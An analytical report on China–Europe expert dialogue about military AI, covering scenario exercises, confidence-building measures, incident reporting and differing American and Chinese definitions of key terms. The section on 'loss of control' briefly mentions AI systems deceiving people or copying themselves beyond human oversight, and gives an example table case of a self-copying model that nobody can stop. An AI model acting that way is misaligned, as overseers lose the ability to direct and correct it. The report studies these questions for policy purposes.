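In 2025, some of the Chinese team stayed in Munich after the China–Europe round for the US–China round. Chen closed the China–Europe meeting and helped to close the US–China one. Xue spoke to the Europeans about AI safety, then briefed the Americans over dinner on China's AI sector. Xiao made a longer trip in 2026, attending the third REAIM summit in Spain on 4–5 February before opening the China–Europe round the following week.

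Sharing trips in this way probably helps a lot to keep the series going. The Chinese experts can also try out an idea with one group and take the response to the next. The Europeans might hear a Chinese proposal before the Americans do, or they might be the practice audience for it.

CISS seems to give the American dialogue priority. According to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026), Xiao spoke on a panel about confidence-building measures at the summit in Spain and presented the US–China dialogue's work on them. The China–Europe dialogue had spent a full session on the subject a year earlier, but CISS did not mention it. She presented the US–China dialogue again in Geneva in June, one or two days after meeting HD, and CISS called it a "flagship" initiative. If that dialogue moved away from Europe or ended, Chinese participants in the China–Europe talks would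 need a new reason to travel, and the Seoul round suggests that a large enough conference would provide one.

### Different priorities

In their summary, the hosts acknowledged that Chinese and European experts had different priorities but did not say what they were. Other sources give some idea of what they might be, but most of these sources are governments and outside analysts, whose views the participants may not share.

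One European concern is humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how wars are fought. In *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that people must keep control and judgement over the use of force because the legal duties are theirs. The ICRC also wants new international rules to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The concern is not only European, since Li specialises in military law, and CISS reported after the Seoul round that both sides expected the basic principles of the laws of war to continue to hold despite AI weapons.

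Governments disagree more clearly about who should write the rules and where. The summit that followed the Seoul round ended with a "blueprint" for military AI that 61 countries endorsed and about 30, including China, did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. At the 2026 summit, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes the Chinese position, which supports a role for the United Nations, rules based on broad consensus, and a balance between security controls and technological development.

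Tom Abram, a French researcher who studies China's role in AI governance, described a deeper difference between the two sides in *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview with the Stockholm think tank ISDP. In his view, the EU mainly wants to protect individuals and society from intrusion, while China wants to empower the state to protect society. China also presents itself as a champion of developing countries and says they should have a part in making the rules. Europeans worry about depending on foreign technology, including China's. Abram spoke mostly about civilian regulation, where these differences are easiest to see, but he also called for more dialogue on military AI, especially where it involves nuclear weapons.

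The hosts discuss some of the hardest subjects in meetings outside the AI dialogue. Three weeks after the second AI round, CISS and HD held an online meeting of 17 scholars on the war in Ukraine and a planned peace summit in Switzerland (CISS, 2024). At their strategic dialogue in November 2025, participants discussed Ukraine again, along with trade, export controls and China's relations with Russia. Economic security also comes up in official talks. The European Commission has discussed "de-risking", meaning reducing risky dependence on other countries, in its digital policy talks with Beijing, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission and China hold second high-level digital dialogue*.

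Separate channels mean that an argument about Russia need not end a discussion about AI, but they also leave gaps. In February 2025, the fourth AI round held a session on AI in modern conflict. This was three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, where both armies were using drones on a huge scale. The war almost certainly came up, but CISS did not mention it. Export controls are just as hard to separate from AI, because they affect which chips Chinese developers can buy and therefore how much trust there is when Europeans propose shared safety standards.

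The two sides can also manage their differences by choosing a danger that both recognise. A CISS scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping US–China framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics where interests overlap, such as the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors. The fifth China–Europe round took much the same approach. But the two sides may differ on which non-state actors they consider dangerous. According to Abram, China wants to protect its social and political order from misuse by non-state actors, which could include someone who uses AI to spread political content that would be legal in Europe. Limiting the agenda to terrorism, biological weapons and attacks on hospitals, rather than "misuse" in general, would avoid most of this problem.

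### What experts can safely discuss

Guest and Williams's memo on Track II topics gives a more practical way to choose an agenda. They wrote it for US–China talks on advanced AI but expected much of it to apply to other countries. They wanted to keep participants from sharing dangerous know-how or revealing how advanced their country's systems are.

Participants can disclose information without handing over a document. Guest and Williams point out that if one side keeps stressing AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it has seen new cyber capabilities in its own systems. Similarly, if a company suddenly tightens its safety precautions, outsiders may guess that its next model is much more powerful. The memo's basic test is whether participants can discuss a topic without using unpublished information about technical details or capabilities. Comparing regulations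 and discussing which risks need international action both pass easily.

Much of the fifth round's agenda also passes the test, including policy documents and incident reporting. Detailed discussion of how a terrorist could misuse a model would need more care. The invented scenarios of the earlier rounds pass as well, because an expert can explain how a commander might misread a recommendation without describing any real system. The memo appeared in May 2024, when the dialogue was already under way, and there is no sign that the hosts followed it. They may have reached similar conclusions independently, as anyone inviting people from two defence establishments would.

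Guest and Williams admit that safer discussions may also be less productive, since some of the best evidence about AI risks is not public. The problem is worse for confidence-building measures, many of which work by telling a rival something it did not know. The memo makes an exception for information that governments choose to release, but experts at a Track II meeting cannot make that choice. They can discuss what a warning about a faulty decision-support system should contain, for example, but a participant who used a real fault as an illustration might reveal a weakness that a foreign military could attack.

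## Scenario exercises and confidence-building measures

Experts from two defence establishments cannot easily discuss a real failure of military software, because whoever brings one up either accuses the other side or reveals something about their own. This is probably why the hosts used invented cases in the second and third rounds. The CISS summary describes two of these cases, one at sea and one on land, and lists measures that might make such accidents less dangerous.

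### Why use invented cases

The organisers decide the facts of an invented case, so participants don't have to argue about what happened or whose waters it happened in, as they might have if they had discussed a real encounter between ships in the South China Sea. Participants can also change the facts one at a time. They can ask whether an officer would still have fired with ten minutes to decide instead of two, which they could not learn from a real incident. Participants are also less likely to make the accidental disclosures that Guest and Williams warned about.

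Discussing fictional cases can bring out disagreements. In June 2022, a separate group of Chinese and European lawyers met to discuss how international law applies to cyber operations. *Navigating Sino-European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Delerue and Yang, 2023) reports that the group used fictional cases in two of its four sessions. The other two sessions, on sovereignty and dispute settlement, ended in broad agreement, but the sessions with cases did not. In discussing a case about a crowd-sourced cyberattack, the Europeans assumed that the law of armed conflict applies online, while the Chinese lawyers thought that rules written for mechanised warfare fitted badly and suggested keeping the spirit of the law rather than its rules. The sessions also covered different subjects, so the cases may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

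The disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the consensus that CISS reported from Seoul on the "basic principles" of the laws of war. The Chinese lawyers in the cyber group had also accepted the principles but had doubts about the detailed rules, and the Seoul wording leaves room for the same doubts.

It is not clear how closely the exercises resembled a wargame. The CISS summary in Chinese calls them *tuiyan*, which can mean a military simulation or just reasoning something through. The published accounts describe groups analysing what might go wrong, and do not mention teams making moves against each other. Participants in that kind of discussion know from the start that the software has made a mistake, which neither the officer nor the government whose ship has come under fire would know in a real crisis. An exercise that gave two teams different information and limited time would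 give a better idea of how people might behave.

Even a simple exercise may be useful in itself. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, where participants proposed table-top exercises as CBMs, along with crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports.

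### The misidentified ship

In the first scenario, a military decision-support system mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. CISS published only an outline, without a location or an ending. It lists poor training data, bias, the problems of automated decision-making, and the lack of standard ways for agencies and countries to communicate after an incident. Extending the earlier fishing boat example can fill in the steps between these failures, which the outline omits.

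An AI system on a naval patrol ship may misidentify vessels because of its training data. It learns to distinguish them using old radar tracks, photographs and radio signals. If most of these came from large merchant ships, a wooden fishing boat may not resemble anything the system has learned to recognise. The boat's crew may also have switched off its identification signal to hide a good fishing spot from competitors, and the system may classify the missing signal as suspicious. An attacker could also have tampered with the training data.

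The system then turns this uncertain evidence into a recommendation, perhaps a red symbol and the words "probable hostile". Its designers must choose how much evidence is enough for a warning. A navy that fears missing an attacker will want a low threshold and will get more false alarms. If the screen shows the label without the uncertainty behind it, the officer cannot tell a strong warning from a weak one.

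The officer may know things that are missing from the software's data, such as that the fishing season opened that morning. But the officer needs time to use this knowledge. The ICRC notes that militaries want decision-support systems partly to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it. If a navy uses all the time it saves to act sooner, the officer has no more time to check than before.

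In the last step, the boat's home government learns that a foreign warship has fired near an unarmed crew. It cannot see what was on the officer's screen, and even a truthful explanation may sound like an excuse, because a state that had fired on purpose could also blame its software. *Trust by Design* (Marijan 2025), a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives a similar example in which a drone strays because of a classification error and the other side takes it for the start of a wider attack.

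Delays within a single government could make this worse. The coast guard might recognise the boat at once but have no quick way to tell the navy, while the foreign ministry finds out from the news. The experts seem to have had this in mind, since they worried about communication between agencies as well as between countries.

### Why most of the warnings could be false

A system can be quite accurate and still be wrong about most of the ships it warns about. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the dialogue.

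Suppose 1,000 vessels pass through an area and 5 of them are hostile. The system flags 95% of hostile ships, or 4.75 on average. It also mistakenly flags 5% of the 995 civilian ships, or 49.75 on average. The officer therefore sees about 55 warnings, and under 9% of them (4.75 out of 54.5) are about hostile ships. This happens without any malfunction, because civilian ships are so common that a small error rate produces many more false warnings than there are real threats.

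| Hostile ships per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4.75 | 49.75 | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% |
| 50 | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 5% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% helps a lot, but two out of three warnings are still wrong. The rate would have to fall to just under 0.5% before a warning was as likely to be right as wrong.

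The bottom row shows one way automation bias could develop. If a navy tests the system on equal numbers of hostile and civilian ships, 95% of its warnings will be correct, and an officer who has watched those trials has good reason to trust it. In waters where very few ships are hostile, only 9% of its warnings will be correct, even though its error rates are the same. The second round's cases were set in peacetime, when hostile ships are rare and warnings are therefore least reliable.

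One officer would need about nine hours to check 55 ships for ten minutes each. Marijan cites press reports that some people using decision-support systems in Gaza spent roughly 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, the officer would check all 55 ships in about 18 minutes. Marijan cautions that Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so it is unclear how representative the reports are.

A second check can make a large difference if it is independent. If the officer looks at each flagged ship through a camera and makes errors at the same rates as the software, but on different ships, the check would confirm about 4.5 hostile ships and 2.5 civilian ones, so 64% of the confirmed warnings would be correct. An officer who simply agrees with the software's label would confirm all 55 warnings, of which only 9% are correct. It might therefore help to show officers the picture before the label,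 or to give the picture to a colleague who has not seen the label. However, an independent check would also dismiss about one in twenty of the hostile ships that the software found.

### The weapon that causes unintended harm

The second scenario concerns AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone and who is responsible when they cause unintended harm. It does not quite match the land case from the second round, which CISS described as a peacetime case about decision support. The hosts may have revised that case or added another. The published version is closer to the afternoon session in Seoul, which dealt with AI weapons and responsibility.

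Together, the two scenarios cover decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, the two technologies that SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compares in a report on targeting. With an autonomous weapon, the human decision may come much earlier, when a commander chooses where to send it and what it may attack.

CISS outlines this case even more briefly, so the following version is also invented. A commander sends armed drones to attack military trucks on a road near a town. The drones learned to recognise trucks from pictures taken in open desert, and one classifies a farmer's lorry as a military vehicle. The operator, who is supervising six drones, has a few seconds to cancel the attack and misses the warning. The drone kills the driver. The other side sees footage of the wreck, decides that its enemy has started attacking civilians, and retaliates against a town.

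According to the CISS summary, responsibility might lie with the AI system, its operators, or those overseeing the decision, whom the Chinese version calls the command level. All three answers are reasonable in this example, because the system was trained on pictures that were wrong for the place, the operator did not cancel the attack, and the commander put one person in charge of six drones near a town. A court cannot punish software, so blaming the system would in practice mean blaming the people who designed, tested or bought it. Many of these people work for private companies, which lengthens the chain of responsibility, as Romansky points out in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

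The experts also wanted to distinguish technical design standards from operational policies. A design standard might require the drone to break off an attack when its target identification is uncertain. An operational policy might forbid commanders to use the drone near towns, or limit how many drones one person supervises. Either could have saved the driver. The danger in having both is that engineers assume commanders will keep the drone away from civilians, while commanders assume the drone can recognise them.

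Establishing responsibility can help limit escalation as well as serve justice. A government that can quickly explain what went wrong, and who will answer for it, gives the other side some reason to believe that the attack was a mistake. Marijan recommends requiring states to investigate such incidents and always holding a human commander accountable. This would be easier in peacetime, because during a war the enemy could learn how to fool the drone from an honest report on why it mistook a lorry for a military truck.

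### What the experts recommended

According to the CISS summary, the experts called for a "phased and incremental" approach to confidence-building measures. The priority is to address technical problems, such as bias and unreliability, and to understand each other's approaches better. The experts also wanted more cooperation in identifying risks and more exchange of information, so that states can communicate and respond in time when an incident occurs or someone discovers a serious vulnerability. The summary's advice to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages is in a separate passage on challenges.

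The summary does not name a specific hotline, a rule for notifying other states, or a timetable. It also does not explain how anyone would know the technical problems were under control. HD already had a more developed text, its draft code of conduct for military AI (Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue), but the summary does not mention it.

It is debatable whether confidence-building should start with making systems more reliable. During the Cold War, states started with communication. As Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, which included notice of naval exercises. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to exchange information about major military activities. Verifiable measures followed in 1986, and a further agreement in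 1990 covered on-site inspections. A hotline requires little of either side, and the two governments could use theirs without first making their weapons more reliable.

Each state can also make its software more reliable on its own and in secret. This should reduce the number of accidents, but it does not build much confidence unless the other side learns of the improvement and believes it.

Starting with technical work still has some merit, since it may be less political than crisis communication. Shoker and colleagues argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for rivals to cooperate on safety while withholding their work on performance. In the ship scenario the two overlap, because a system that is better at recognising fishing boats is also better at picking out warships. But Chinese and European experts could agree on how to test such systems without sharing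 any results. For example, they could recommend that trials include a realistic proportion of civilian ships, since the illustration above shows how misleading an even split can be.

Any exchange of information about incidents needs a threshold for what to report. In the same illustration, the system wrongly flags about 50 civilian ships in every 1,000, and most of their crews would never notice. Reporting every error would make the serious cases hard to find. States could report only cases in which a warship fires on, boards or diverts a civilian vessel. They should probably report these whether or not AI was involved, because the navy may not know at first what caused the mistake and may not want to say.

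A navy could slow down decisions by requiring a minimum wait, a second officer's approval, or an attempt to contact the ship by radio before using force. Any delay helps a ship that really is hostile, so the navy would want exceptions, and officers under pressure might use them too often. But a state can slow down its own officers without a treaty. In peacetime it has good reasons to do so even if its rival does not, because shooting at fishing boats would damage its own interests.

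### More concrete proposals

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) contains the most detailed model for handling incidents. The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures for conventional forces among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States. When a state's forces are involved in a dangerous incident, it should explain the incident to the other states through a contact point, and any affected state can ask for clarification. Miotto wants states to use the same procedure for incidents involving AI. They would also share the location, the type of equipment and the nature of the error, such as a misidentified target, possibly through the OSCE's existing communications network.

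Other measures would apply before anything went wrong. States would tell each other about their budgets, research and doctrine for military AI, and discuss them at seminars for senior officers. They would also demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to foreign representatives. For example, a state could show how an armoured vehicle navigates around an obstacle without revealing its software or training data.

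The Vienna Document's incident procedure suits the misidentified ship well, but the document's list of weapons leaves out warships, and China is not an OSCE state. Miotto's study also leaves out warships. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, does not expect the document to cover AI soon because Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed so much trust. Miotto therefore proposes voluntary measures and encourages states elsewhere to create their own versions. For China and Europe, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea may be a better starting point.

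Marijan proposes an international registry, perhaps under the United Nations, to which states would submit annual reports on their military AI, including accidents and near misses. They would use a secure channel to report accidents that affected another country. The registry would be voluntary, and states would probably be especially reluctant to disclose near misses. Marijan expects holdouts to come under pressure as more countries join. That pressure might work on middle-sized states that care about their reputation, but it seems less likely to work on China or the United States.

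Marijan's other main idea is a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force. It would record how people and software divide the work, how much operators have to handle, how the system can fail, and who can stop it. It might have caught the problem of one operator supervising six drones. A state could carry it out privately and publish only the method, which makes it easier to accept than the registry but less reassuring to others.

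The EU's AI Act sorts civilian uses of AI by risk. It prohibits the riskiest uses and, for high-risk ones, requires good data, clear information for users and human oversight. The Act does not cover systems built only for military purposes, but Romansky thinks international talks could borrow its method and spend less time on definitions. States would first map the risks, then decide which military uses to prohibit and what conditions to put on the rest. A system for identifying ships would presumably count as high-risk, so its developers would have to document their training data, where the problems in the first scenario begin.

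Romansky also wants an international body that would probably provide expertise at first and could eventually help with outside audits and testing. This is a much bigger project than a contact point. European governments kept defence out of the Act because they wanted to decide such matters themselves, and China has even less reason to accept a military version of an EU law. Mapping risks first is easier to transfer, and the China–Europe experts had already started doing so with their four categories.

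### The problem of checking software

Inspectors can count tanks and satellites can photograph them, but Romansky acknowledges that outsiders have much more trouble finding out whether a weapon contains AI, how advanced it is and what it is for. Software can also change overnight, so an inspection's findings may soon be worthless. Miotto adds that experts are unsure whether anyone can reliably test military AI, and that states with advanced systems are unlikely to admit their weaknesses to rivals. Jin, a commentator quoted by Geopolitechs, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state worries that others will break the rules while it follows them.

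Miotto proposes looking at military hardware and behaviour. If a drone starts patrolling a border, the neighbouring state may care more about why it is there than about how well its navigation software works. This approach is convincing for drones and new vehicles, which other states can see. It helps less with decision-support systems, because a patrol ship looks the same from outside whether or not its officers use one.

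Romansky argues that confidence-building measures can work without verification. He distinguishes capability-based measures, such as arms limits and verification agreements, from behaviour-based ones, such as hotlines and regular talks. AI makes capability-based measures much harder but has less effect on behaviour-based ones. Cyber security offers some precedent, since outsiders cannot count weapons there either. According to Miotto, the OSCE adopted sixteen voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges on doctrine and vulnerability reporting. Even unfriendly states tend to accept exchanges on doctrine, though they are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises.

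The OSCE's experience also shows that CBMs offer little protection against a government that has decided to attack. Russia took part in both the Vienna Document and the cyber measures, and then launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CBMs can still help governments that do not want a war avoid starting one through a misunderstanding.

Of these proposals, a contact point for incidents at sea seems least affected by the difficulty of checking software. Each side can test it with routine calls. If a warship fires on a fishing boat, the other side can also see whether the ship stops firing, helps the crew and leaves the area, which is better evidence than any statement about an algorithm. The doubts about earlier US–China crisis channels also apply here, since a hotline is useless if nobody answers. The experts' summary does not address the additional problem of whom China would call in Europe.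 European warships belong to national navies, so Chinese officials would need to know which capital to contact, or the Europeans would have to agree on someone to answer on behalf of them all.

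## Defining terms and writing a joint record

Suppose China and a European country set up a contact point for incidents involving military AI without defining "incident". One navy might call only after an accident with casualties, while the other calls whenever its software mislabels a ship. The navy that calls often would soon suspect the other of hiding incidents, even though both would be following the agreement as they understood it.

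Experts could help to prevent this by finding out what the other side means by "incident", adopting a single definition, or agreeing on what a navy must do after an incident, such as calling within six hours. The phrase "shared understanding" can cover all three, but learning a definition commits nobody to anything, whereas a duty to call would eventually need governments to approve it.

Governments can agree on terms and on policy in either order. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that nuclear weapons should stay under human control, but they did not publish a definition of "control". CISS sees their agreement as a foundation for further cooperation. The European Union and the United States, by contrast, have a joint list of AI terms but regulate the technology quite differently.

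### What the China–Europe summary records

The hosts' summary of the first four rounds is four pages long, not counting profiles of the two organisations. The English version is dated April 2026 and the Chinese version June 2026. CISS posted the English version on 18 June, the day after its delegation met HD in Geneva. An entry dated 16 September on CISS's list of reports begins with the same paragraph, so it is probably a repost.

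According to the summary, Chinese and European experts consistently agreed that addressing AI's risks to international security is urgent and that dialogue should continue. The summary lists the four groups of risk described earlier, from technical weakness to damaged relations between states. It then covers the scenarios, confidence-building measures and three challenges: transparency, the speed of decisions and the role of private companies. It recommends continuing regular expert meetings and making them more useful to policymakers, partly by inviting observers.

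The experts' agreement on the two main points is unsurprising, because anyone who thought the risks remote or the talks pointless would probably have declined the invitation. Their call for more dialogue does address what should happen next, but another meeting is about the least demanding thing a dialogue can recommend.

On the challenge of transparency, the experts described AI systems as "black boxes" and wanted more research on explaining how the systems reach decisions, more exchange of information, and smaller gaps between national rules. This mixes two problems. Sometimes nobody, including the developer, can tell why a system flagged a ship. At other times a navy knows why but keeps it secret, because an enemy could use the explanation to disguise its ships. Research may help with the first problem, but it won't persuade navies to share what they know.

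The summary's passage on speed calls for "appropriate human control and final decision authority" but does not define this or any of the summary's other main terms. A Pentagon directive quoted in the Brookings glossary similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Governments can accept such wording without changing how they fight, since each decides for itself what is appropriate.

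The hosts also want governments and companies to divide their responsibilities more clearly, but they do not suggest how. For example, a navy that buys its ship-recognition software may need the supplier's help to explain an accident, but the supplier may not want foreign governments or other customers to hear about the fault.

### The English and Chinese versions

The two versions have the same structure and mostly match. Some of the clearest differences concern how far the experts agreed.

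| Subject | CISS, English version | CISS, Chinese version (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Heading on risks | "Shared Understanding of Security Risks related to AI" | "Perceptions of AI security risks" |
| What participants did | "identified a common set of risks" | "discussed" risk-related topics |
| Agreement on the two main points | "consistent agreement" | "sustained and highly consistent consensus" |
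| What is urgent | AI-related "international security risks" | "security risks" brought by AI |
| Wider agreement | "broad consensus on the need to address risks" | "many points of consensus" on addressing risks |
| Reason to keep talking | Existing understandings and remaining differences | Differences of opinion |
| Advice on regular meetings | Continue them | "Consider" maintaining them |
| Observers | People from defence, foreign-policy and governance institutions | "Official representatives", as appropriate |

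The wording on risks matters most. One listed risk is that AI may make states more willing to use force. A reader of only the English version could reasonably cite this as a risk that both Chinese and European experts recognised. The Chinese version supports only the weaker claim that they discussed it, and experts may discuss a risk at length because they disagree about whether it is exaggerated.

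In another small change, the Chinese text no longer specifies that the urgent risks are international. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, a reader could take them to include accidents with civilian AI, whereas the English wording keeps the focus on relations between states.

The wording of the advice on observers could affect who attends. The English version explicitly includes defence institutions, whereas a diplomat would be enough under the Chinese one. The Chinese version is clearer on affiliation, since "official representatives" can only mean people sent by a government, while the English "governance institution" could mean a regulator or a university institute. If serving officials attended, even as silent observers, the talks would become Track 1.5 under the stricter definition.

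The differences between the two versions are mixed, so they do not clearly show that CISS oversold the talks to one audience. The Chinese version describes a stronger consensus, but it presents the list of risks more cautiously and states disagreement more openly, giving it as the reason for meeting again. "Highly consistent" is a routine phrase in Chinese official writing, as "shared understanding" is among mediators, so the stronger wording may not mean that anyone agreed more strongly.

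Comparing the versions shows that nobody matched them line by line, as negotiators would for a bilingual treaty. The comparison cannot reveal what people said in the room, such as whether a European objected to "common" or a Chinese expert to "defense". The different dates also do not establish which text was drafted first, because the hosts could have drafted in Chinese and finished the English sooner.

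CISS probably wrote at least some of the report's text, and HD presumably accepted it. Both versions describe China and Europe as two major forces for peace, and the Chinese version puts "two major forces" in quotation marks. This is a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy towards Europe, so HD is unlikely to have come up with it. The report also belongs to a CISS series and gives only CISS's contact details.

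Neither version lists the participants or indicates that they approved the text. It is best read as a summary by the hosts, which would need only the two organisations' consent. This is a normal way to report on private talks, but it makes "participants agreed" a weaker claim than it sounds. The hosts could have recorded disagreements without naming anyone, as Delerue and Yang did for the Chinese and European lawyers who discussed cyber operations. Even a sentence such as "most European participants wanted stricter rules for target identification" would give a new participant more information than the acknowledgement that priorities differed.

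### Parallel glossaries

The US–China dialogue has a much better record on definitions. According to Brookings (2025), the participants noticed early on that they could not understand each other's views precisely without shared definitions. Each team then wrote and published its own definitions of terms that both wanted to discuss, rather than trying to negotiate a single list.

The American experts take definitions from US government publications where they think it appropriate, but stress that none of their entries is official. The Chinese experts similarly use military dictionaries, national standards and government papers. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* presented the glossary as a contribution to public knowledge, to be published in stages.

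At the Munich round in February 2025, for example, Xiao Qian and Tucker Hamilton, who had run AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, chaired a session on terms for AI risks. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms and each then defined nine. Brookings and CISS published their definitions in March. In January 2026 both sides added "loss of control". That made ten new terms in the 17 months after the American glossary first appeared, which is slow for such a fast-changing technology.

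In China Daily's report, a speaker named Kahl called the result a "shared glossary", while Brookings calls the glossaries "parallel". "Parallel" is more accurate, because the two sides share a list of words and know each other's definitions but have not adopted common definitions.

Experts from the European Union and the United States tried the more ambitious option of writing a single list, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, partly to bring the two sides' approaches to AI risk closer together. For the second edition, they asked outsiders for comments, added 13 terms and amended 24. If two allies had to revise that many entries, China and the United States would probably find a joint list very hard to write. Parallel glossaries let them publish without settling every disagreement, but give neither side much reason to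 change its position.

The nine American entries from March 2025 appear to be catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional and unintentional escalation, strategic stability, dual-use technology, and "out of control AI-powered military crisis". The last entry is partly about governments losing control of events, including when leaders cannot tell which of their own actions will make a crisis worse. This could continue after someone has switched the AI system off.

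Even fluent English speakers need the glossary for some of these terms. Many AI researchers use "existential risk" to mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The American glossary requires only permanent harm to 20% of the world's population, or the loss, even temporary, of half the world's infrastructure or livable environment. It defines a catastrophic risk by the same thresholds, applied to a single country. The experts cite a book on American defence planning in the 1960s, when officials used similar percentages to work out how much nuclear destruction would deter the Soviet Union.

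The thresholds are precise but have odd results, because the one for permanent harm to people is 20% of a country's population. An event that permanently harmed about 140,000 people in Luxembourg would count as catastrophic, but one that harmed 200 million people in China would fall short of the required 280 million or so, and would count only if it also did enough damage to infrastructure or the environment. Chinese experts who knew the definition might well object to it, and they could do so before anyone built a reporting system around it.

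### What counts as "loss of control"

In the American glossary, loss of control means that people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include the system deceiving people, improving itself or copying itself. The Chinese definition, which CISS published in a paper by Li Qiang, applies when either the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

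The first alternative makes the Chinese definition much broader, as a few invented cases show.

| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to other computers and nobody can stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Software labels a fishing boat as hostile, but the officer can overrule it | Not loss of control | Arguably loss of control, because the software failed at its intended task |
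| A terrorist gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon | Probably not, because the model follows its user's instructions | Li lists this as a type of loss of control |

Suppose the two governments promised to report every loss of control in a military system. Read literally, Li's definition might require China to report ordinary errors its officers had already corrected. The United States would report only cases in which people could no longer direct or oversee the system. Li may not have meant to include every mistake, since he also writes that loss of control usually involves abnormal behaviour. A reporting agreement would have to specify whether corrected errors count.

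The terrorist case reveals a different disagreement, over who is supposed to be in control. The terrorist can direct the model, but the developer and the state have lost control of dangerous knowledge. Li takes this category from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. English speakers would normally call it misuse, as CISS did in its March 2026 Chinese report on non-state actors, to which Li contributed a chapter. Participants at a meeting on "loss of control" could therefore expect to discuss different subjects. This could have happened in Munich in February 2026, when the US–China agenda included both loss of control and misuse by non-state actors.

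Chinese leaders do not always use the broad meaning of "loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a speech in which Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Xi mentioned preventing misuse separately, which suggests that he distinguished between the two.

Li, a military lawyer, also suggests borrowing two tests that lawyers use in international law to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group it supports. A state has "overall control" if it helps organise or plan the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li proposes applying these tests with an AI system in place of the armed group.

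The choice of test would matter a lot in the earlier example of a drone that mistakes a farmer's lorry for a military truck. The army that equipped the drone and planned its mission would have overall control, but not effective control of the attack on the lorry, because nobody ordered it. The analogy with armed groups needs care, because an armed group makes its own decisions and may disobey its sponsor, while a drone is the army's own equipment. A government could use the stricter test to avoid responsibility for a weapon it chose to build and send out.

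Li acknowledges that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control in AI. The English-language literature has a similar gap. Müller and Snell (2026) found that even authors who discuss the subject extensively do not first define control. Their own definition, based on "setting and getting of goals", allows for both the American concern with directing a system and the Chinese concern with whether it does what people intended. The disagreement between the two glossaries is therefore only partly national, since it could easily arise between two American researchers.

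### What counts as "meaningful human control"

Diplomats and campaigners often say that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control." The American glossary's definition requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. The Chinese experts noted that the phrase is not an official military term. They took it to mean that a person confirms what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes (CISS).

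An officer who approves each target after glancing at a label for 20 seconds seems to satisfy the Chinese definition, because a person has confirmed every strike. The officer would probably not satisfy the American one, because a label is not enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. A different problem arises if a commander knows that an area of sea contains only enemy warships, sends a well-tested drone to attack them, and then loses contact with it. This may satisfy the American definition, because the decision was informed and the weapon reliable. But it does not satisfy the Chinese definition, which requires a person to confirm the target before the strike.

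Both governments could promise meaningful human control and then accuse each other of breaking the promise, each with some justification. An agreement would need to specify when a person must decide and what that person must know. The China–Europe experts came close to addressing this in Seoul when they discussed keeping a "human in the loop", but a person in the loop may have very little information.

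Neither glossary is binding on any military, but in such cases knowing the other side's definition helps negotiators see what wording they still have to draft.

### Chinese terms at the United Nations

In June 2026 Xiao presented Chinese concepts of military AI to a much larger audience, at three days of informal talks in Geneva attended by UN member states and non-governmental organisations. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, called the talks the first such gathering under UN auspices. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, set aside an hour on the opening day for terminology in its agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It asked participants what the "military domain" is, what "responsibility" means, and how AI safety differs from AI security, a distinction that is awkward to express in Chinese.

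According to CISS, Xiao drew on policy documents and official positions to explain "China's understanding of key concepts related to military AI". CISS did not report which concepts she discussed, how she defined them or how anyone responded. Her role differed from the one she has in Track II talks, where experts can explore ideas their governments have not accepted. Foreign diplomats would have had good reason to treat her definitions as close to official.

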